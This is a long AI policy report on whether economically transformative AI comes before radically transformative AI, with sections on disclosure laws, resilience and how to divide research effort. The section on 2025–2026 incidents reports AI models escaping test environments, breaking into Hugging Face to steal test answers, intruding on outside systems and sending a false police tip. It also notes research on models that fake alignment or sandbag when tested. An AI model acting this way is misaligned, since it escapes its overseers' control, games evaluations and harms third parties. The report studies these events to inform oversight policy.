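METR's assessment of Anthropic was a partial test of this prediction, because it provided the kind of evidence about the pace of progress that the workshop had wanted. Some forecasters, including the AI 2027 team, changed their forecasts in response. But they already thought an intelligence explosion was plausible, so their reaction doesn't show that the same evidence would persuade people who expect a plateau.

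Workshop participants generally wanted companies to disclose more, though they disagreed about whether the law should require it. One option is for companies to give the government detailed information and the public a general summary. That would suit cases like METR's, in which the most informative evidence was also what Anthropic least wanted its competitors to read. Another option is to protect whistleblowers even when what they report is legal, since a company breaks no law by speeding up its research enormously.

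Mandatory disclosure might have drawbacks. Some participants with government experience said that companies were quite willing to share information informally. Strict rules could put lawyers in charge of what companies share, and could keep requiring the wrong information after the technology had changed.

### What became visible in 2025 and 2026

The clearest warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had no direct internet access, only a channel for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that channel, worked their way to a computer that was online, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

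Earlier incidents had received much less attention. The blog post *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several of them. The table lists some of the main incidents alongside the American response.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What US officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude for 80–90% of the work in several attacks | 2025 | November 2025 | Held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
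| Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test environment and posted on public websites | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, with no duty to disclose |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Mid-July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Introduced a bill on 23 July and sent letters to OpenAI on 3 August |
| Claude models sent visa applications to the State Department and a false tip to police | May to August 2026 | October 2026 | Demanded immediate disclosure, then published voluntary guidance in mid-October |

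People outside OpenAI learned of the break-in because the victim, Hugging Face, detected the attack and announced it, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the available evidence suggests that OpenAI itself didn't know until that announcement. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but doesn't say when.

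Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had got into three outside companies' systems since April. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu explains that Claude hadn't needed to break out in these cases because a contractor had left internet access open by mistake. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months before anyone looked.

Anthropic was also slow to notice the false police tip one of its models sent in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic noticed it in late September and that the Philadelphia police heard about it in early October. If an agent misbehaves only on its own company's computers, outsiders may never find out. CNAS cites Greenblatt's point that companies are under much less pressure to disclose such incidents.

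Whether people notice a warning also depends on how it is presented. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the July attack was new, and that it got a response partly because it made a good story and OpenAI stressed its importance. Anthropic, by contrast, had described the Mythos escape in a 244-page technical document. The post slightly understates how the July attack differed from earlier incidents. The Chinese hackers had directed Claude, whereas nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and the post concedes in a note that finding and using an unknown flaw was unusually serious. Still, if presentation matters as much as the post argues, the companies being watched have a good deal of influence over which warnings people hear.

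### How closely the incidents resemble the later danger

OpenAI's models took a long series of steps to get around limits that people had set, which is behavior that matters for a future takeover. But OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and there is no sign that they were seeking lasting power. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards on purpose. A company could therefore repair its test environment and learn little about controlling a model that hides its intentions.

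Earlier experience could be misleading if models conceal their goals or abilities. CNAS notes that researchers have found some models that act as if they share people's goals only while being tested, and others that deliberately do badly when they detect a test. If stronger models do this more skilfully, a few years without serious incidents could mean either that the models are safe or that they have become better at deceiving testers.

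One response is to track types of behaviour instead of damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied a set of warning indicators to the summer's incidents and found behaviours such as deception and taking resources without permission. The American guidance of October 2026 takes a similar approach. As Hoefer explains, it counts an incident whenever an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near-misses.

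None of this would help much with gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI systems followed every instruction. Hacking incidents are a warning about one kind of danger, and could draw attention away from others.

### What governments did

Congress reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack, which *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates to 11 July. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act twelve days later, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model that had, for example, sabotaged a shutdown instruction or caused ten deaths.

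The bill may not cover the systems it was meant to address. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it applies to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as an internal prototype that it never meant to release, so the bill might not have covered that model. It also might not cover a company that kept its best systems for its own research, which is how a radical shift would most plausibly begin.

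A bill that Representative Moran introduced on 25 June, before the attack, comes closer to that case. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says that developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries, including evidence that a model can speed up AI development on its own. The seven days would start when the company discovered the problem. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before the discovery, so better monitoring would have helped more than a tighter deadline.

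More proposals followed. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported a bill on 21 September to set national standards for finding and stopping dangerous agents. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026) described a Senate hearing on 30 September that ended without agreement on what to do next. Britain's response was milder still. A regulator said it was monitoring the situation, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*.

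Legislators had passed most of the binding rules before the July attack. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the American laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the law's signing to July 2026, the month of the attack, and the first audits to 2028.

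The European Union had stronger powers ready. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month, about five months after the attack. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

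China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

People did respond to the warning, but within weeks they produced mostly letters, bills and voluntary guidance. The Commission could go further because it already had a law to use. A precursor period would probably be most useful to governments that had prepared for it.

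### A few years at most

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, thought in 2018 that it would give people a chance to test safety methods and policymakers a chance to understand what was happening. But he expected the whole process to take only a few years, in a world that was already changing very fast, and thought people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

Legislation can take longer than that. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. The Illinois audits will start in 2028, but AI 2027 predicts a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies slow down. If that prediction is right, the audits will start after the most important change they might have detected.

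Governments can act faster when they don't need a new law. American agencies published their guidance within about a week of Anthropic's October disclosures. But governments must also be able to understand what companies tell them. According to CNAS, the American centre responsible for evaluating advanced AI has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

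### Whether institutions would come out weaker

A turbulent period could also use up the trust and attention that governments would need later. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of the strategy game Intelligence Rising. The game's facilitators found that AI could be dramatically destabilising even before RTAI. Governments were usually slow and reacted to the previous generation of technology, which added to the instability. Players often split into national blocs, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

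These are the impressions of three facilitators, and the game is about a race, so the frequency of conflict in it is weak evidence of how likely conflict is in reality. The finding about slow governments is more convincing because there are some real examples of it from 2026.

Gradual change may also make safety harder. After a sudden jump, a careful developer with the first very powerful system would face only human opponents. If several companies built such systems at about the same time, safe systems would have to compete with unsafe ones. Christiano accepted this argument when a reader made it, and said that some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

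The 2026 evidence on institutions is mixed. The United States gained a White House task force and a shared definition of an AI control incident, but its federal and state governments were fighting over who should make the rules. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and noted that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law.

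Holding AI companies liable for harm could make later warnings harder to notice. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the harm their agents cause, as other manufacturers do for faulty products. This would give them a good reason to be careful. But as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report records what a company knew and when, which is what someone suing it would want to read. Unless the law protects honest reporting, companies may leave that information out.

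## Where AI policy researchers should put their attention

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI policy researchers were preparing for RTAI as if it would arrive suddenly, and neglecting the harm that TAI could do. They pointed out that alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, is irrelevant to some of that harm. For example, if secret police use AI to watch dissidents, making the AI do what the police intend does not help citizens.

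The final version of their paper still calls change on the scale of electricity "a neglected topic". It adds a tactical reason to discuss TAI, because the many people who thought RTAI was centuries away or impossible might still be willing to talk about something smaller. This reason has weakened. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that "long" timelines now means 10 to 20 years, where it once meant more than 30.

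### The near-term and long-term camps

The complaint about neglect was part of an older quarrel. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described a faction of "futurists", who wanted attention to go to AI that could radically transform the world, and one of "presentists", who wanted it to go to AI that already existed or soon would. The presentist Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had called talk of existential threats a distraction from discrimination by algorithms already in use. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

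Baum thought futurists and presentists disagreed because they had different starting points. Many futurists start from ethics. If future lives count as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then anything that might change the long-run future matters most, and AI is one candidate among several. Presentists start from existing systems and ask how they affect people. TAI fits neither approach well, because it would have much larger effects than the presentists' usual examples, but a strict futurist might still dismiss it as a detail.

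Baum wanted the factions to stop arguing and do things that would help with both kinds of AI. He suggested encouraging AI researchers to care about their work's effects on society, doing technical research that applies to any AI system, and making lasting policy. Writing rules for today's AI, for example, teaches lawyers and officials things they will need later. The European Commission's use of an existing law in 2026 supports this point. He also liked rules worded generally enough to survive changes in technology. His example, a rule to choose whichever AI design is more beneficial to society, would survive them but seems hard for a regulator to enforce.

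*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) makes a similar case for cooperation. People worried about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could affect how things turn out much later. People worried about the present could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term.

A more useful contribution for placing TAI came from Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They noticed that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions:

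- How advanced is the AI?
- How far in the future are its effects?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

AI can be near-term in capability and long-term in impact. Algorithms already in use, for example, could change privacy norms for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that because researchers had only the labels "near-term" and "long-term", they had neglected issues in between, such as the state of whole industries five to ten years ahead. TAI falls largely in this neglected middle range.

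They said they chose their own research partly because it was in the neglected middle. Whittlestone co-wrote both this paper and the one on TAI, so the two complaints about neglect are not independent.

They also give an example of the camps misreading each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon and so didn't consider it a threat. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he was answering, had never assumed it was coming soon. People could make a similar mistake about the order of TAI and RTAI. Even a proof that TAI will come first wouldn't show that work on RTAI can wait, because some of that work may take longer than the precursor period.

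Later attempts at reconciliation were more modest. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. But people who agree on shared projects still have to decide how to divide the rest of the money and staff.

### Is TAI still neglected?

As of 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve, Stanford and elsewhere track AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and legislators hold hearings on them. But few people seem to study how the changes AI causes before RTAI would affect RTAI's arrival, for instance by changing who is in power or what tools governments have.

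In December 2025, Forethought strongly criticized current thinking about advanced AI. In its view, many people who plan for advanced AI consider only the fastest and most decisive scenarios, while others dismiss rapid change altogether, perhaps in reaction. Forethought thinks knowing which changes will come first would be at least as useful as knowing when AI will reach a given level.

Others disagree about which way the field leans, or whether it leans at all:

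- Ord believes that people already working on the transition to advanced AI are hedging strongly against its early arrival. He suspects some have gone beyond hedging and are betting on it.
- A commenter on his essay thinks they hedge badly. There is too much alignment research and too little work on gaining time, and research on most other problems assumes that decades remain.
- The forum writer tlevin (2026) isn't sure that the field's division of effort is far off.
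- Kapoor and Narayanan see a different gap. Safety researchers study which harmful things AI can do, and know strikingly little about how attackers actually use it.

The older dispute over how much priority to give existential risks also continues. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued for addressing more urgent harms before existential ones, especially as research funding tightens.

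These are all impressions, since none of these writers counts staff or spending, and Ord admits that it is hard to know the full range of work. He and tlevin also discuss how soon advanced AI will arrive, which bears on whether TAI will come first but doesn't settle it. Someone could expect RTAI in 2040 and still think it will arrive abruptly. So the claim of neglect is plausible for the part of the field that worries about extreme risks, but no longer very plausible for AI policy as a whole.

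### Priorities on three paths

Forethought describes three paths the next stage could take and asks what people should do now if they knew which path they were on. It uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its reference point.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with the same institutions in charge | Preparing to automate safety research; preparing a coordinated slowdown; making the first superintelligent systems safe |
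| Turbocharged economy | Technology and society have changed quickly; there are more billionaires and many people have lost their jobs; different groups may hold power | Technical and legal frameworks for AI agents; keeping power balanced among people, and liberal governments relevant and legitimate |
| Epistemics first | AI is built into how people find information, decide and coordinate, for better or worse | Groundwork for ambitious coordination; ways to tell which AI tools deserve trust; protection against assistants that mislead their users |

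The turbocharged economy is the closest of the three to TAI as economists would recognise it.

Advice that suits one path can be bad for another. Suppose a researcher spends two years designing a better way to brief today's officials on AI emergencies. That could be very valuable in a silent intelligence explosion, when those same officials would have to respond. On the epistemics-first path, Forethought recommends giving less priority to plans that rely on today's decision-making processes, because AI may have replaced or greatly improved them by then.

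Forethought thinks that people who concentrate only on AGI are implicitly betting on the silent path. It considers the case for that bet weak, though it doesn't call the bet clearly wrong, because current AI already seems close to capable enough to bring about several large changes, technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps, and adoption can speed up suddenly once a product is good enough.

Events since then have weakened that argument. Anthropic's progress has sped up, largely out of public view, while American productivity growth has stayed ordinary. This combination is roughly what the early part of the silent path would look like. The rarity of jumps is also less reassuring than it seems, because a company can get far ahead of everyone else's *use* of AI through fast but continuous progress.

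Forethought's second objection, which has held up better than its first, is that people in its field may be badly placed to help on the silent path. If a few companies make the crucial decisions over a few months, most policy researchers will have no part in them unless their work has already changed a company's plans or a government's powers.

### Leaving later problems to later people

Forethought gives several reasons to work on whatever change comes first. Only people alive before that change can prepare for it, but people living through it can still prepare for the next one. More people will probably be working on AI by then, because interest in it keeps growing, and they may have AI systems to do much of the work. To use invented numbers, if a thousand researchers work today on a problem of the 2040s, and a million AI researchers take it up in the 2030s, the early work may hardly matter.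 People also predict near events better than distant ones.

This advice is sensible if people can be fairly sure that later researchers will have enough time and trustworthy AI systems, but neither is safe to assume. If RTAI arrives three years after TAI, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate will be ready in time only if negotiations start before TAI arrives. Forethought accepts that work on some later problems has to start early.

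The argument also supports putting TAI ahead of RTAI only for people who already believe that TAI comes first. In a silent intelligence explosion, the radical change comes first. The rule of leaving later problems to later people then implies working on RTAI immediately and letting superintelligent systems help with unemployment afterwards, which is what Forethought recommends for that path.

### Changing the order on purpose

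People may also be able to influence the order of events. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous, because people would face superintelligence without whatever help earlier AI could have given them. If that path is fairly likely but not inevitable, it may be worth speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate or that reliably automate safety research. Funders could invest in these tools, and governments could adopt them early.

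The other way to change the order is to slow down AI research, as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is meant to do. A slowdown needs every leading company to cooperate, or governments that can force them to. Speeding up a useful tool is much easier to start, because it takes only a funder and a team.

A tool that improves government decisions may arrive too late, because it has to get through testing, procurement and training, the same delays that hold back AI in hospitals. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, a tool that begins its first pilot project in 2026 probably won't have changed much by then. Some tools could also speed up AI development, since software that coordinates hundreds of people and AI agents would be useful to an AI company too. Forethought therefore favours speeding up changes that are peripheral to progress towards superintelligence. Screening for fake documents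 might qualify, but a general system for managing research projects probably wouldn't.

Forethought suggests practical questions for people who want to study the order of these changes before trying to influence it. What abilities does each change require? Is anyone already paying for it, and who would resist it? How long would it take to go from a working system to a changed society? These questions are hard, but no harder than forecasting when AGI will arrive, which people already put a great deal of effort into.

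### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that don't depend on knowing whether transformative or radically transformative AI will come first. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a handful of closely watched organisations may be safer if superintelligence is coming, but that it concentrates power and leaves everyone else with weaker defences if AI is a normal technology. Releasing models openly has the opposite benefits and risks. They doubt that any compromise between the two policies would work.

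They also reject giving each future a probability and calculating which policy does best on average. An insurer can set prices using past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a useful set of past cases nor an exact model. Probability estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by factors of ten or more.

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war over a decade is different, because no measurement today could settle it. Kapoor and Narayanan think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, since the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. Even if they are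 right, that is a good reason to fund the research.

What they recommend is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups:

1. Protecting institutions that any shock could damage, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules, international cooperation and more technical experts in government.
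3. Direct preparations, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known risks.
4. Spreading AI and power over it more widely, through competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

They call the first three groups of policies "no regret" because those policies should help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But "no regret" only means that a policy is unlikely to backfire. It still takes money and officials' time, and a government with room for two new programmes has to know which two would help most.

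In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* defended resilience again. It replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change jobs slowly but thought its dangers might justify banning the release of some models. The paper conceded that the delays that slow AI's economic effects don't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or redesign a hospital.

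They still thought that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are so close behind the best ones. Governments should use that time to strengthen defences. They could test the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders better. Their favoured precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. It has been far better at this than unaided humans for years, and anyone could download it, but defenders also used it to fix their systems.

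That precedent is a poor guide to a radical shift, in which the company with the best AI keeps it to itself and defenders can't practise with it. Fixing known flaws would still help, since an escaped system would have fewer easy targets. But a hospital that has prepared for the models on sale may not be ready for one that a company has been using in secret.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in 2025 that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs, and be immediately shut down and redesigned, long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the break-ins of 2026 showed that minor jobs work as a test only if somebody checks the results.

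Resilience also has a political problem, as they acknowledge. It needs legislators, agencies, companies and local services to cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict AI companies more or less alone. When they wrote, the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. Their explanation of why governments have neglected resilience also gives us reason to expect the neglect to continue.

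### Working on the most urgent case even if it is unlikely

The top comment on Ord's essay, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that most people in the field should concentrate on scenarios in which AI research is fully automated soon. The commenter puts the chance of this at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The argument doesn't need it to be the likeliest outcome, because the commenter thinks each person can make more difference there:

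- Fewer people will have had time to work on the problem.
- The world will have changed less, so people can plan around companies, technical methods and politicians they already know.
- The danger is greater, which usually means there is more of it to reduce.
- Work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well.

tlevin shows how much difference this kind of reasoning can make. He begins with Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will occur, then weights each period by how much one person's work could matter in it. Decisions before 2029 count three times as much as those from 2029 to 2036, and decisions after 2036 count a third as much.

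| When decisions occur | Share of importance | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

A period with 15% of the importance ends up with the largest share. In tlevin's example, this is enough to make a two-year master's degree a bad investment instead of a good one. But the weights come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and he says they could be "totally wrong".

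The main reply is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors present as a rough note. They point out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. On their estimates, the future is 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than if it happens by the end of 2027, mostly because a very early start makes it likelier that a few people end up with all the power. Someone should therefore prefer to prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there. (This is before considering which date is likelier.)

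They think skilled researchers and policymakers who can start now may well pass that test. Funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. Waiting also lets resources grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. For people trying to make the future better *assuming* that no takeover occurs, the best opportunities are probably in scenarios more than ten years away.

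Ord adds that slow projects lose less value than people fear. A book takes about five years to have much influence. He thinks there is a one in five chance of transformative AI (in his larger sense) within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were 50%, as the commenter estimates, the book would keep half its value, which is a serious loss but not obviously a reason to abandon it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for AI.

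These points all concern early and late arrival. They apply only roughly to sudden and gradual arrival, but the main considerations are the same. A sudden arrival leaves others less time to notice the problem and is probably riskier.

### An example of dividing the effort

The following model is this report's own and leaves out a good deal. Suppose RTAI arrives either in a sudden, radical shift, with probability *p*, or gradually after a period of TAI. A field puts a share *s* of its effort into preparing for the sudden case and the rest into the gradual one. Work on the sudden case matters *a* times as much if that case occurs as work on the gradual case does if it occurs instead. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort on a case adds the same benefit, and the tenth researcher adds much less than the second.

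The expected benefit is then, apart from a constant,

*pa* ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*).

At the best split, moving a little effort from one case to the other gains nothing. This requires *pa*/*s* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), which gives

*s* = *pa* / (*pa* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance of a radical shift | Best share for the sudden case if *a* = 1 | If *a* = 3 | If *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
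| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

With *a* = 3, a one-in-five chance of a radical shift justifies spending more than two fifths of the effort on it. People who work on an outcome they consider unlikely aren't necessarily irrational or alarmist.

But the best use of the *next* researcher depends on where others already work. Suppose the field has ten units of effort and eight already go to the sudden case, with *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 3. One more unit in the sudden case adds 0.6 × ln(9/8), or about 0.07. In the gradual case it adds 0.8 × ln(3/2), or about 0.32, more than four times as much. The next eight units or so should therefore go to the gradual case. The existing split would be right only if the chance of a radical shift were about 57%, or if *a* were 16.

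So two people can agree on *p* and *a* and still give opposite career advice because they have different impressions of what everyone else is doing. This is a problem because nobody has properly counted the field. The eight out of ten used here is invented, and the true figure could easily be below five if labour economists and ordinary regulators count as part of the field.

The value of *a* is also easy to get wrong. Part of the case for tlevin's factor of three was that few people are working on the urgent scenario. The logarithms already account for how crowded each case is, so anyone who uses that factor as *a* in this formula counts neglect twice. Forethought's point about the value of the future would also lower *a*. If someone could reduce the risk of takeover three times as much in the sudden case, but the future at stake were worth 30–50% more in the gradual one, *a* would be between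 2 and 2.3.

The most important omission is work that helps in both cases. Suppose each unit of work on the sudden case is also worth half a unit in the gradual case, but work on the gradual case doesn't help in the sudden one. The gradual case then already has the equivalent of six units. The next unit adds about 0.135 if it goes to the sudden case and 0.123 if it goes to the gradual one, so it should now go to the sudden case. If half of the benefit transfers in both directions, the next unit should go to the gradual case again. The commenter's claim that work on the urgent scenario transfers better than other work may therefore matter more than the scenario's exact probability.

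The model also assumes the decision is final, but people preparing for a sudden arrival can change jobs if it doesn't come, while people preparing for a gradual one may find out too late that they were wrong. This favours putting somewhat more into the sudden case at first. On the other hand, the model assumes *p* is fixed, and some work on early uses of AI might reduce *p*. The model also has only two cases, so it doesn't separately represent a surveillance state or a slow loss of human influence.

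Kapoor and Narayanan would object to using the formula because nobody knows *p*, and they are right that it can't produce a trustworthy budget. But a funder who refuses to name a probability still has to divide the money, and the division will favour one case or the other. The funder can at least use the formula to work out how likely a radical shift would have to be to justify that division.

### What each measure is worth

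People can support some measures without choosing between the cases. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people who disagree sharply about the next decade support many of the same policies. They want more alignment research and ways to control AI systems even if alignment fails. They also want independent audits and governments that understand the industry, and they think AI shouldn't yet have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, although Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it.

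They agree less about how much each measure would achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan consider alignment one useful protection among several. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it becomes essential with very advanced AI, because they expect the other controls to fail.

A measure's details can also determine whether it helps in both cases. A transparency law that covers only products on sale could, like the AI Kill Switch Act, miss a company that automates its research in private. Extending the law to internal models might cost little more and would make it useful in a radical shift. Working out such details seems a better use of a policy researcher's time than arguing over whether transparency is a near-term or long-term cause.

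Labour policy depends most on whether transformative AI comes before radically transformative AI. Retraining and changes to unemployment insurance suit a transition that takes years. In a radical shift they would come too late to matter much, except perhaps for income support that a government had already set up to start automatically. International coordination would be useful in both cases, but in a sudden shift only agreements already in place would help.

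The ratings in the table are this report's own judgements.

| Measure | If TAI comes first | If RTAI arrives suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | High. Researchers can learn from weaker systems in wide use, but it does little about obedient AI in the wrong hands. | Very high, for methods that are ready in time or that AI systems can safely develop further. |
| Transparency | High. Officials and the public can see how people use AI and where it fails. | High if it covers internal models and the pace of research, and very low if it covers only released products. |
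| Labour policy | High. Governments have time to support people who lose work and to adjust as they learn. | Low, apart from income support that starts automatically. |
| International coordination | High. Countries have time to negotiate, and AI tools might help them. | Very high for a slowdown agreed in advance, and low for anything still under negotiation. |
| Resilience | Very high. Defenders can use much the same AI as attackers and improve after each incident. | Moderate. Earlier repairs limit the damage, but defenders may face AI far better than their own. |
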